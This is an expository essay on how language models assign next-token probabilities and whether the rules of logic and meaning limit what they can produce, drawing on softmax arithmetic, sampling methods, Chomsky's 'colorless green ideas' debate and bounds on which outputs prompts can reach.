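# Next-token prediction and the limits on what language models can say: statistical generalisation, logical and semantic rules, and the range of reachable ideas

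## Tokens, probabilities and rules

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all write their replies this way. Nobody programs into this procedure the rule that a statement and its denial cannot both be true, or that a bachelor has no wife. Some people conclude that the rules of logic and meaning do not constrain a language model's output at all. Others answer that models learn the regularities of language so thoroughly in training that they hardly ever produce text that breaks those rules. Which new ideas a model can produce depends partly on which side is right, and partly on what "can" means, a word the two sides often use differently.

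### How a model produces text

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are single tokens, but the German word *Energieinhalt* ("energy content") takes three in an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026). The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers of a neural network. In a transformer, the design behind most current models, each layer also mixes information from other tokens into each token's list, weighted by relevance. This is how the numbers for "it" in "The student chose the class because it was easy" come to carry the information that "it" refers to the class.

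The patterns of activity that carry such information are called the model's representations. Engineers use the word loosely, for almost any pattern that correlates with something in the input. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use a stricter definition, in which the pattern must carry information about a feature and the network must use that information, so that altering the pattern alters the output in a matching way. Correlation isn't enough, because a pattern can correlate with a feature without affecting the output. They add that a real representation, unlike a mere correlation, can misrepresent its object.

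The last layer yields one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

P(token i) = e^(logit i) / (sum of e^(logit j) over all tokens j)

In a toy example, a model with a vocabulary of three tokens gives them logits of 5, 2 and −3 after the words "The capital of France is". The exponentials of these logits add up to about 155.85.

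| Token | Logit | e^logit | Probability | −ln(probability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 5 | 148.41 | 95.2% | 0.05 |
| Lyon | 2 | 7.39 | 4.7% | 3.05 |
| banana | −3 | 0.05 | 0.03% | 8.05 |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to all three logits would leave them unchanged. The logit for "banana" is 8 below the logit for "Paris", which makes "banana" e^8, or about 2,980, times less likely. The exponential of a logit is always above zero, however low the logit is.

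The software must then choose a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely one, which makes text repetitive, so most systems draw at random according to the probabilities. They usually also divide the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, "Paris" rises to 99.75% and "banana" drops to about one in nine million. Many systems also discard the least likely tokens before drawing. This does set some probabilities to zero, but it happens after softmax, and whoever runs the model can switch it off. Discarding these tokens is useful because, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, a vocabulary contains so many odd tokens that their small probabilities add up, and plain random sampling picks them often enough to produce weird sentences. If odd tokens hold 1% of the probability at each step, the probability that a text of 100 tokens contains at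 least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

The probability of a whole string follows from the chain rule, which multiplies the probability of each token given everything before it:

P(x1 x2 … xn) = P(x1) × P(x2 given x1) × … × P(xn given x1 … xn−1)

In the textbook's running example, "all" follows "So long and thanks for" with a probability of 0.44, and "the" comes next with a probability of 0.77, so the continuation "all the" has a probability of about 0.34. A special end token closes the string, and its probability is multiplied in like any other. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) defines a language model as a probability distribution over complete strings, and the end token lets the model meet that definition. However, *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) explains that even when the next-token probabilities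 at each step sum to one, the probabilities of all finite strings can total less than one, because some of the probability goes to texts that never end. In practice, a limit on length prevents this.

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so it shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. If every token in a 100-token answer has a probability of one half, which is fairly high for a single token, the whole answer has a probability of about 8 × 10^-31. Even an ordinary paragraph is therefore very improbable as an exact string.

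### What training does to the probabilities

Pretraining sets the billions of adjustable numbers that the network uses to compute the logits. The model processes a passage of real text, and at each position the training program looks up the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. In the toy example, the loss is 0.05 if the text continues with "Paris" and 8.05 if it continues with "banana" (last column of the table). The program averages the loss over many positions, adjusts every number in the network slightly in the direction that lowers the average, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The formula has no term for truth or consistency, which can lower the loss only to the extent that they help predict what people wrote. At any one position, the loss falls as the probabilities of all the other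 tokens shrink towards zero, but softmax keeps them above zero. If a model did give a token a probability of exactly zero and that token then appeared, the loss would be infinite.

After pretraining, developers train the model on example conversations and human preferences, and then often on tasks where a program checks the answer and rewards correct ones (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). This training changes the next-token distribution, though sometimes at only a few positions. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared a model's distributions before and after reward training, at each position of its answers to competition mathematics problems. Under one training recipe, more than 83% of positions showed almost no change, and under a stricter one, more than 98%. Where the distribution did change, probability mostly shifted among tokens that were already plausible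 candidates. These few shifts accounted for the gain in accuracy. When the team put a small share of the original model's token choices back into the trained model's answers, performance fell to its old level.

"Next-token prediction" therefore describes how a model's training began and the form of its output, but not everything that happens in between. Treating it as a complete description is what Millière and Buckner call the "redescription fallacy".

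### Support, mass and two kinds of rule

A model's support is the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero. Probability mass is the share of the total probability that falls on a given set of outputs. A set of outputs can make up most of the support but hold very little of the mass. For example, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different strings of 100 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish, and softmax keeps every one of them in the support. A model is useful only if it puts almost all of its mass on the tiny fraction that a person might have written. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) bases its definition of a well-trained model on roughly this condition.

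Any rule about text divides strings into those that follow it and those that break it. A hard constraint gives every string that breaks the rule a probability of exactly zero. By the chain rule, each of these strings must then contain at least one token whose probability, given the tokens before it, is zero. A soft constraint only makes their total probability small. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", a good model gives "are" far more probability than "is", but it still gives "is" some.

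A logical rule is a rule of valid inference or consistency. "The shop is open and the shop is not open" breaks one, and a reader can see this without knowing what a shop is. A semantic rule comes from what words mean. "My neighbour is a married bachelor" breaks one, but the reader has to know what "bachelor" means to see it. "Paris is the capital of Italy" breaks neither kind of rule, and recognising that it is false requires knowledge of the world. The distinction between logical and semantic rules is not perfectly sharp, since replacing "bachelor" with "unmarried man" turns the second example into a logical contradiction. The distinction between breaking either kind of rule and stating a falsehood matters more, because a model could follow every logical and semantic rule and still make only false claims about the world.

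A sentence's low probability does not show which of these faults it has, or whether it has any. In 1957, Noam Chomsky gave the example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but meaningless, and argued that a statistical model might judge it as remote from English as the same words in reverse order. The evidence that Millière and Buckner review indicates that he was wrong about what statistical models can learn of grammar. But a model can still give a contradiction, a falsehood and an unusual truth the same very low probability.

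Rules of logic and meaning apply to assertions, but a string of words can appear in a text without being asserted. Logic textbooks print contradictions as examples, mathematicians assume false statements in order to refute them, and characters in novels talk nonsense. A model with a hard ban on the words "a married bachelor" could not explain what is wrong with them. An output violates the rules only if it presents a contradiction as true, and the two halves of the contradiction may be ten pages apart. Whether a given token completes a violation therefore depends on everything before it, and no list of forbidden phrases could capture the rule.

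### Strings and ideas

A model asked for the capital of France may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", which all express the same answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) define the probability of an answer as the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it. If the three phrasings have probabilities of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.15, the answer has a probability of at least 0.75. Nobody can list every phrasing, so they estimated the sum by drawing many samples and using a second language model to reduce each one to a short answer. In models that had only been pretrained and that answered without working step by step, the share of samples that agreed on an answer roughly matched how often that answer was correct.

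An idea here means a content that many strings can express, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of those strings. For longer texts, this sum is far larger than the probability of any one string. If an argument has 10^20 phrasings, each with a probability of 10^-30, the argument has a probability of 10^-10. Likewise, a model may contradict itself often even if each particular contradiction is very improbable, because there are so many possible contradictions.

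Someone has to decide which strings count as the same idea. Soatto and colleagues treat a meaning as a class of equivalent sentences, which need not share any words. They hold that the standard of equivalence must come from outside the text. Any standard will do for statements about capital cities, but two competent readers could disagree about whether two pages express the same new theory in physics. The probability of the idea is then only as definite as their agreement.

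### Three senses of "reachable"

An output is *possible* if its probability is above zero, meaning it is in the support of the model's distribution. It is *likely* if it can be expected to appear within a realistic number of samples. It is *elicitable* if some prompt makes it the model's top output. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) takes the idea of elicitability from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, and defines a model's reachable set as the outputs that some added prompt text can steer it to. Reaching an output from every starting prompt is a much stronger property than reaching it from one particular prompt, and *GenCtrl* (2026) treats the two separately.

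These senses do not always coincide. "Repeat after me" makes almost any short sentence elicitable, even one that is very unlikely as an answer to an ordinary question, but the idea then comes from whoever wrote the prompt. A string can also be possible after every prompt without being elicitable, if every prompt makes some other string more probable.

The third sense needs a number. If an output has probability p, one sample misses it with probability 1 − p, and k independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

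1 − (1 − p)^k

An output with probability p = 10^-6 has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a million samples. At p = 10^-12, the chance is about one in a million. It takes about 1/p samples to have a 63% chance of seeing an output, and about 3/p to have a 95% chance.

The p in the formula is the probability of one output for one prompt, so an average over many prompts is misleading. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Invisible Leash?* that a small model answered 4% of the questions in a leg-counting task correctly at the first attempt. If every question had a 4% chance of being answered correctly, the model would have solved practically all of them within 1,024 attempts, but it solved only 40%. On most of the questions, the chance of a correct answer must therefore have been far below one in a thousand, even though softmax gave every correct answer some probability.

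A realistic number of samples depends on who is sampling. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) drew 4.2 million completions from a tiny model trained on children's stories and still found many of the rarest types of text missing. They could still estimate the probabilities of these types by deliberately sampling towards rare cases and correcting for the bias. They cite a figure of about 10^15 tokens a month for Google's Gemini. If that came to 10^12 responses of a thousand tokens each, an output with p = 10^-12 would have a 63% chance of appearing within a month, although no test before release would have found it. An output with p = 10^-30 would take about 10^18 months to appear at that rate.

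### The argument and the counter-argument

Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so every string up to the length limit also has a probability above zero. No rule of logic or meaning is therefore a hard constraint on the model's output. Some people conclude from this that language models are not bound by these rules and can express any idea that can be put into a string.

Their opponents accept that every sequence of tokens has a nonzero probability, but reply that the representations a model learns in training determine its logits, and therefore which sequences are likely. On this view, the rules act as soft constraints that rule out nothing in principle but are strong enough to limit what a model will produce in any realistic number of samples.

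## The argument that no output is ruled out

The argument that rules of logic and meaning do not bind language models has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Softmax gives every finite string of tokens a probability above zero.
2. A rule that bound the model would give the strings that break it a probability of exactly zero.
3. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the text it reads, and not for validity or truth.
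4. So no rule of logic or meaning binds the model.

The premise about pretraining is meant to counter the objection that training might have taught the model the rules without making it assign zero probability to outputs that break them.

*The Modern Library of Babel*, by the anonymous blogger THQIHVE5, illustrates the premise about softmax with a Jorge Luis Borges story in which a library holds every possible arrangement of letters. The library contains every truth and every falsehood, but most of its books are gibberish. If the books were made of tokens, the library would hold every text an untrained language model could produce. A trained model could produce the same texts, but with different probabilities.

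### Whether every string gets some probability

In theory, softmax gives every token a probability above zero, as the argument requires. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) uses this property to prove that a transformer generates an endless text with probability zero. The numbers that enter the first layer stay within fixed bounds however long the text is, because each token's list of numbers is the sum of an entry from a finite dictionary and a position code between −1 and 1. Every layer is a continuous function, so the last layer's outputs also stay within fixed bounds. Within those bounds, softmax keeps the probability of the end token at or above some fixed number ε greater than zero. The probability that a text is still going after n tokens is then at most (1 − ε)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* proves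 the same result for many popular families of models.

The same reasoning gives every token in the vocabulary a guaranteed minimum probability, so every string has one too, though it can be very small. If a model has 50,000 tokens and its lowest logit can be as much as 40 below its highest, the guaranteed minimum is roughly 10^-22 for a single token and 10^-2200 for a string of 100 tokens.

Models even give probability to token strings that no training text could contain. The program that splits text into tokens always splits the same text in the same way. GPT-2's turns "the" into one token, so its training data never spells the word as "th" followed by "e", although the two spellings look identical on the screen. In *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) call such strings noncanonical and count hundreds of them for the phrase "Hello, world".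 They removed all noncanonical strings from several models' distributions, scaled up the rest, and measured how much better the models then predicted real text. The gain in bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of probability that the canonical strings held before. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gain was 1.4 bits per text, which puts that share at about 2^-1.4, or 38%. The training data never breaks the splitting rule, but the model learned it only as a soft constraint, so roughly six in ten complete texts sampled from the model would contain at least one noncanonical split. Each such split is very unlikely, but a long text has many places where one could occur.

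Real computers do produce zeros, because they round. In half precision, a 16-bit number format, the smallest positive number is about 6 × 10^-8, so softmax returns exactly zero for any token whose logit is more than about 17 below the highest. In 32-bit arithmetic, the gap must be roughly 100.

Samplers that discard unlikely tokens create further zeros on purpose. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, compared several ways of doing this. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Epsilon sampling drops every token below a fixed probability, and the team's own method, eta sampling, lowers that threshold where many continuations are plausible:

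threshold = min(ε, √ε × e^(−h))

Here ε is a small number such as 0.0009, and h is the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens.

The sampling method affects which continuations are ruled out. When a document begins with "Donald", the second-largest GPT-2 model gives "Trump" a probability of 96%, so top-p sampling with p at 0.95 rules out every other continuation. When a prompt lists countries with their capitals, top-p sampling allows only the correct capital, whereas epsilon and eta sampling also allow other continuations.

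Softmax itself can also be replaced. Hewitt and colleagues note that some researchers regard its inability to output zero as a defect. One proposed alternative is sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo introduced in 2016. It subtracts the same amount from every logit, turns negative results into zeros, and chooses the amount so that the remaining numbers add up to one. For logits of 1, 0.6 and −3, the amount is 0.3 and the probabilities are 0.7, 0.3 and exactly 0. With the logits from the earlier toy example (5, 2 and −3), "Paris" would get all of the probability, and "Lyon" and "banana" none. A sparsemax model needs a different loss function, one that stays finite when a token with zero probability appears in the training text. Such a model still predicts next tokens, so the guarantee that no token has zero probability comes from softmax and not from next-token prediction itself.

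So the claim about softmax needs some qualifications: it holds in exact arithmetic and with plain sampling. The qualifications do not help the rules of logic, though. Rounding, cut-offs and sparsemax all put their zeros on tokens with low scores, whatever the reason for the low score. "The shop is open and the shop is not open" consists of common words in a normal order, and a cut-off that removed "not" after "the shop is" would also stop the model from reporting that a shop is closed. Hewitt and colleagues themselves consider it very difficult to work out which whole sequences a cut-off disallows. (Developers can also block chosen tokens according to an explicit rule, but then the rule comes from outside the model.)

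### Small probabilities as smoothing

Hewitt and colleagues also offer an explanation of why models spread small probabilities so widely. They treat a model's next-token distribution as a mixture of two others:

P(model) = λ × P(true) + (1 − λ) × Q

P(true) is the distribution of real text, which gives some tokens zero probability. Q is a smoothing distribution that treats all tokens nearly alike, and λ is the weight on P(true) in the mixture, a number near 1. Training favours mixing in some Q because the loss is very large when a token appears that the model gave almost no probability, and the model cannot determine exactly which tokens have zero probability in real text. Developers also often show a model each training text only once, so every step tests it on text it has not seen before. It is therefore safer for the model to keep a little probability on every token.

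Suppose λ is at least 0.8 and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. A token that real text would never contain at that point gets a probability of at most about four in a million, but all such tokens together could hold up to a fifth of the probability. Hewitt and colleagues show the effect with a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four. Without smoothing, its text was coherent over short stretches. After they mixed in a uniform distribution, the text became gibberish as soon as the model drew one stray word, because the resulting context had not appeared in its training data and the next word could come only from the uniform distribution.

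If this is right, the probability of "banana" after "The capital of France is" is a precaution against surprises in the training text, not evidence that the model treats "banana" as a legitimate answer. The team calls the mixture an idealisation, however, and its weakest part is the assumption that Q is nearly uniform. One of the oldest disputes about statistical models of language shows that small probabilities can carry a lot of information.

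### Chomsky's sentence and Pereira's model

In *Syntactic Structures*, Chomsky (1957) compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with its reversal, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Only the first is grammatical. English speakers read it with normal intonation and remember it more easily, whereas they read the second like a list of unrelated words. Chomsky assumed that neither string, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English. He concluded that any statistical model would treat them as equally remote from the language, and that being grammatical is therefore different from being probable. Similarly, he argued, a speaker may never have heard "whale" or "of" after "I saw a fragile", but knows that only "whale" is grammatical there. In a footnote, he declined to call a better statistical account unthinkable, but said he knew of none without obvious flaws.

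Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, identified the hidden assumption, which is that a statistical model must give zero probability to whatever it has not seen. That is true of a model that only divides counts by totals. But statisticians already knew how to reserve some probability for unseen events, and I. J. Good had published one such method, due to Alan Turing and himself, in 1953. Pereira then built a model that predicts each word from the one before it by way of 16 hidden word classes:

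P(next word given previous word) = sum over classes c of P(next word given c) × P(c given previous word)

The model learned its word classes from newspaper text. It can estimate the probability of a pair it has never seen, such as "green ideas", from what usually follows words that are used like "green". It assigned Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" a probability about 200,000 times higher than that of the same words in reverse order.

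This ratio depends heavily on the model. Peter Norvig repeated the test for his essay *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* with a cruder model that had no word classes. He trained it on books from 1800 to 1954, so that the training text could not include the famous sentence, and got a ratio of about 10,000. *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously* (Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues, 2018) reported a ratio of only about 38, using the probabilities of three-word sequences. None of these models gave the reversed string a higher probability than the original sentence.

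Sprouse and colleagues still defend part of Chomsky's case. They took all 120 possible orders of the five words, paired each with every other, and asked people which string in each pair was more acceptable. People preferred three other orders to Chomsky's own, including "green colorless ideas sleep furiously". The scores of two kinds of statistical model, corrected for sentence length and word frequency, accounted for only 10% to 20% of the variation in the human ratings. A model can therefore get the famous pair right and still match human judgments only loosely. Both kinds of model were much weaker than today's transformers, so the result is little evidence of what current models can learn.

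Hao (2025), in *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success*, calls Chomsky's claim clearly false as stated, but offers a more charitable reading. On this reading, a statistical model cannot tell the two strings apart unless it can generalise from what it has seen to what it has not. Every language model can do this, so on this reading the two camps agree.

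People who argue from softmax repeat Chomsky's mistake in reverse. He reasoned that the two strings were equally remote from English because both had zero probability, while they reason that the strings are equally open to the model because both have a probability above zero. Both lines of reasoning leave out the 200,000-to-one difference in probability between the strings.

### Whether a rule needs zeros

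The premise that a binding rule would give violations zero probability assumes that a binding rule cannot be broken. The law of gravity binds drivers in this way, but a speed limit also binds them, because they are at fault when they break it. Rules of logic bind people as a speed limit does, since people who contradict themselves have made a mistake. People do this quite often, so logic would not bind them if a binding rule had to make violations impossible.

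Linguists have considered the same question about grammar. In *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018), Marvin and Linzen describe assigning zero probability to every ungrammatical sentence as the most extreme position one could take, and an impractical one. They ask only that a grammatical sentence be more probable than a closely matched one that differs only in being ungrammatical. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025), Hu, Wilcox and colleagues add that zero probabilities would be undesirable, because a useful model has to handle the ungrammatical text people write.

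They also explain why a sentence's probability is a poor guide when it stands alone. They treat a string s as the expression of a message m, which the writer has put into words either grammatically (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0):

P(s) = sum over all m and g of P(s given m and g) × P(g given m) × P(m)

A common message with a grammatical error can therefore be more probable than a rare message without one. GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", because people rarely write about several moons. No probability threshold could separate grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones. There are infinitely many grammatical strings, and their probabilities cannot add up to more than one, so all but a finite number of them must be less probable than any given ungrammatical string.

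Hu and colleagues tested these ideas on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. When they pooled the English sentences, probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical ones poorly, and no measure based on it scored above 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they compared the two sentences within each pair, which had nearly the same message, the models gave the grammatical one a higher probability about 80% of the time. A model can therefore have learned a good deal about a rule without giving any violation a probability of zero.

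The natural way to look for a logical rule, as with grammar, is to compare the probabilities of two sentences, such as "He is a bachelor, so he has no wife" and "He is a bachelor, so he has a wife". Success with grammar doesn't guarantee success here, since many grammatical errors are visible within a few words and a contradiction may not be. But the premise is false unless "binding" means "impossible to break", and with that meaning the conclusion is much less interesting than it sounds, because it would be true even of a model that contradicted itself once in 10^50 answers.

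### What the loss leaves out

The pretraining loss contains no term for validity or truth, so it treats a false belief that many people write down like any other pattern. Hao points out that some of the information in training text is wrong, and that larger models are more likely to repeat misinformation from it.

The lack of a term for logic in the loss function does not settle whether a trained model respects logic. The loss has no term for grammar, spelling or French either, yet models learn all three because the text they predict follows them. Results on matched sentences, for example, are evidence that models learn grammar. Whether a model learns a rule depends on how consistently the training text follows it and whether following it helps to predict the next token. Proofs and program code follow the rules of logic closely, but arguments on the internet often do not. Later training,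 in which a program rewards correct answers, adds a direct incentive that the premise leaves out.

### Whether a broken rule yields an idea

If a model produces a string that breaks a rule, whether it has reached an otherwise unreachable idea depends on which rule it broke. Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" breaks several. The lecture notes *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) point out that nothing can be both colorless and green, that ideas do not sleep, and that an object cannot sleep furiously. "Colorless green" is a contradiction to anyone who knows what the words mean. "Ideas sleep" is what philosophers call a category mistake, because it applies a word for what animals do to something that is not the kind of thing that could do it. Readers tend to repair such a phrase by taking a word in another sense. A sleeping idea, for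 example, could be one that nobody has worked on for years. Read this way, the phrase expresses a good idea, but the idea is also consistent.

Many ideas that people call revolutionary departed from accepted theory without breaking logical or semantic rules. For about two thousand years, geometers took it as certain that, given a straight line and a point not on it, exactly one line through the point never meets the first line. In 1733 Girolamo Saccheri assumed that this was false, hoping to derive a contradiction. He instead derived a series of strange theorems, which he rejected as repugnant to the nature of the straight line. A century later, Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai each accepted such theorems as a new geometry, in which many lines through the point never meet the first line and the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees.

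In 1868 Eugenio Beltrami showed how to interpret the new geometry inside Euclid's. If "plane" means the interior of a circle and "straight line" means a chord of it, then many chords through a given point do not meet a given chord. With a suitable definition of distance and angle, the other axioms still hold. Any contradiction in the new geometry would therefore also be a contradiction in Euclid's. Lobachevsky and Bolyai had overturned an accepted belief without breaking any rule of logic. The AI results of 2026 that refuted accepted conjectures did the same. A model can produce ideas of this kind without breaking the rules of logic, but it must give enough probability to statements that its training text mostly denies.

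Philosophers disagree about whether real contradictions express ideas at all. Ludwig Wittgenstein held in the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921) that nobody can think anything illogical. One defence of this kind of view is that statements are informative because they exclude possibilities. "The shop is open" excludes the possibility that the shop is closed, but "The shop is open and the shop is not open" excludes every possibility and leaves the listener with nothing. A standard formal theory of meaning identifies a statement's content with the set of possible worlds, or complete ways things could have been, in which it is true. A contradiction is true in none of them, so every contradiction has the same content, the empty set. If an idea is a content that many strings can express, then all the contradictions in a model's support express the same empty idea.

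The trouble with this theory is that people seem to have many different impossible ideas. Squaring the circle and dividing an arbitrary angle into three equal parts are both impossible with ruler and compass, but a person can attempt one without attempting the other. Gottlob Frege's system for deriving arithmetic from logic contained a contradiction, which Bertrand Russell pointed out in 1902. It would be odd to say that Frege had expressed no idea, or the same idea as somebody who writes that a shop is both open and not open. Philosophers such as Graham Priest and Daniel Nolan therefore add impossible worlds to the possible ones. Two contradictions can then differ in content because they are true in different impossible worlds. But it is hard to decide which sets of sentences should count as worlds. If every set does, then even two phrasings of the same thought can differ in content, and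 there are as many ideas as strings.

Frege's case makes the reply from impossible worlds hard to reject. But the reply gives little support to the claim that freedom from logic usefully widens the range of a model's ideas. None of the extra ideas is true, unless some contradictions are true, as Priest and a few others believe. Their value depends on what people can do with them afterwards. For example, later logicians recovered most of Frege's arithmetic by replacing the axiom that caused the contradiction, and the resulting theory is, as far as anyone knows, consistent.

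### Support without mass

The part of the argument that survives is that a softmax model gives every string a nonzero probability, including contradictions and nonsense. This doesn't establish how often a model produces them. The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi, who has argued that language models refute Chomsky's approach to language, asked ChatGPT for sentences like "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), a reply to Piantadosi, quotes him as acknowledging that it "does not as readily generate wholly meaningless sentences". The model mostly produced something else, even though the prompt asked for meaningless sentences and softmax gave every one of them some probability.

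THQIHVE5 also moves from support to probability mass and reaches a pessimistic conclusion. The blogger sorts all possible texts by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss per token and is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step. Conventional texts have low perplexity, and the blogger expects groundbreaking ones to have high perplexity. As perplexity rises, the number of possible replies to a question grows enormously but the number of correct replies does not, so correct replies become harder to find.

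The blogger was writing mainly about models that answer without working step by step, and the counting argument is reasonable for them. But a proof that is very unlikely straight after the question can become likely after many pages of work, because the probability of each token depends on all the text before it. The support is the same whether or not the model works step by step, so it cannot be used to tell these cases apart.

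Any two softmax models with the same vocabulary and length limit also have the same support, even if one was trained only on formal proofs and the other on randomly chosen tokens. If giving every string a probability above zero freed a model from logic, these two would be equally free of it, although the first would mostly write proofs and the second would write gibberish.

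## How architecture and prompt length limit outputs

A string can have a probability above zero after every prompt and still be impossible to obtain with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. The simplest reason has nothing to do with neural networks. Greedy decoding involves no chance, so each prompt leads to exactly one output. A vocabulary of |V| tokens allows |V|^m prompts of m tokens, and these can yield at most |V|^m different outputs. There are |V|^n strings of n tokens, so the share of them that the prompts can reach is at most

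|V|^m / |V|^n = |V|^(m − n)

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 10-token prompts can produce at most one in 50,000 of all 11-token strings and one in 10^423 of all 100-token strings.

The same counting limit applies to any deterministic program, such as one that unpacks zip files. It doesn't restrict the output when the prompt may be just as long, because the prompt can contain the whole text with an instruction to repeat it. Whether real transformers come near this limit, and whether they can repeat any given text, depends on how they are built.

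### How much one prompt vector can carry

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, derive an upper limit on what a model can output from a few numbers describing its architecture. They call a string accessible if some prompt makes the model produce it under greedy decoding. The prompt can be a soft prompt, made of vectors (lists of numbers) that go straight into the first layer and need not correspond to any token. Every ordinary prompt is a special case of a soft prompt, so if no soft prompt can produce a string, no ordinary prompt can either.

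Suppose each vector consists of d numbers between −r and r. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the team assumes that the model treats numbers closer together than some ε as the same. Each number then has at most about 1 + 2r/ε distinguishable values. A prompt of m vectors contains d × m numbers, so the model can distinguish at most

(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

prompts, and greedy decoding can produce at most that many outputs. Mathematicians call this a packing bound, because it counts how many small balls fit into a space without overlapping. Strings of n tokens outnumber the distinguishable prompts as soon as

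n > m × d × ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln|V|

The threshold grows in proportion to m. Beyond it, each additional token divides the largest possible share of accessible strings by |V|.

For example, take d = 1,000, r/ε = 500 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Each number in the vector has about 1,001 distinguishable values, so a single vector can carry at most 1,000 × 6.91 / 10.82, or about 639 tokens. The accessible share of strings then falls steeply, to at most one in 10^54 at 650 tokens. Ordinary prompts are more limited because each position holds one of 50,000 tokens rather than one of 10^3000 vectors. For them, counting the possible prompts gives a tighter limit of one output token per prompt token.

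To test the prediction, the team used a procedure that Yuri Kuratov and colleagues developed in 2025 to fit 1,568 tokens into a single vector. They froze a model's weights, adjusted one to five prompt vectors to make a target text as probable as possible, and checked whether greedy decoding then reproduced the text exactly. Half of the targets were passages from books, and half were strings of randomly chosen tokens. For both kinds, nearly every attempt succeeded up to a certain length, beyond which the success rate fell sharply. The length at which half the attempts succeeded rose almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors.

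Book passages could be considerably longer than random strings before the attempts began to fail. Meyer and colleagues suggest that natural text has structure the model can use, so the prompt has to supply less information. If a model already gives "America" a high probability after "the United States of", the prompt doesn't need to make that word more likely.

For book text, the simplest form of the formula gave a theoretical limit 8 to 20 times the measured one, depending on the model. For Pythia 1B, a small open model, it allows about 2,230 tokens per vector, while the measured figure is roughly 290. The gap narrowed to a factor of 5 to 11 after accounting for the fact that real vectors fill only part of the available space and that some tokens are easier to elicit than others. Part of the remaining gap may come from the search for prompts, which proves a string accessible when it succeeds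 but can miss a suitable prompt that exists.

### Prompts of unlimited length

The formula gives no upper bound if the prompt can grow without limit, since more vectors mean more distinguishable prompts. Under a stronger assumption, Meyer and colleagues also prove that a transformer has only finitely many accessible strings, however long its prompts are. They assume that the model treats two long prompts as identical if they differ only slightly *on average*, even if a few positions differ a lot. In an alternative version of the proof, they assume that the model is insensitive to deleting or duplicating some small fraction of the prompt's tokens.

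The argument depends on the assumption, described as trivially true, that changing 0.001% of the tokens in a prompt makes no difference. In a million-token prompt, that is ten tokens, enough to remove a password that the user is about to ask for, or the "not" from a crucial sentence. A transformer computes weighted averages over its prompt, and if the weights are bounded, the influence of any fixed number of tokens must eventually become too small to affect the output as the prompt grows. The assumption is therefore reasonable for some fraction of the tokens, but that fraction may be so small that the limit never matters.

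The size of the resulting bound supports the same conclusion. With d = 1,000 and r/ε = 500, the theorem guarantees inaccessible strings only beyond a length that is a number with more than 3,000 digits, and no computer could write out a text that long.

To illustrate the limit, the team fine-tuned several models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens and then gave them longer ones. Accuracy stayed near 100% for short strings and collapsed beyond a length that varied from model to model. This resembles the predicted pattern, but the models failed at lengths that fit in an ordinary context window and are vastly shorter than the theoretical threshold. A simpler explanation is that the models learned a way of copying that worked only for the lengths they were trained on. Failing to copy a string also doesn't show that the string is inaccessible, because a different prompt might produce it.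 The team leaves a direct test of the theorem to future work.

### What random sampling adds

Most systems draw tokens at random, so they may still produce a string that greedy decoding never yields, but that string has a probability of at most one half after any prompt. To see why, suppose that a string has a probability above one half after some prompt. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, none of which is greater than one, so each token must also have a probability above one half. Each token is then the most likely one at its position, so greedy decoding would choose every token in turn and produce the string.

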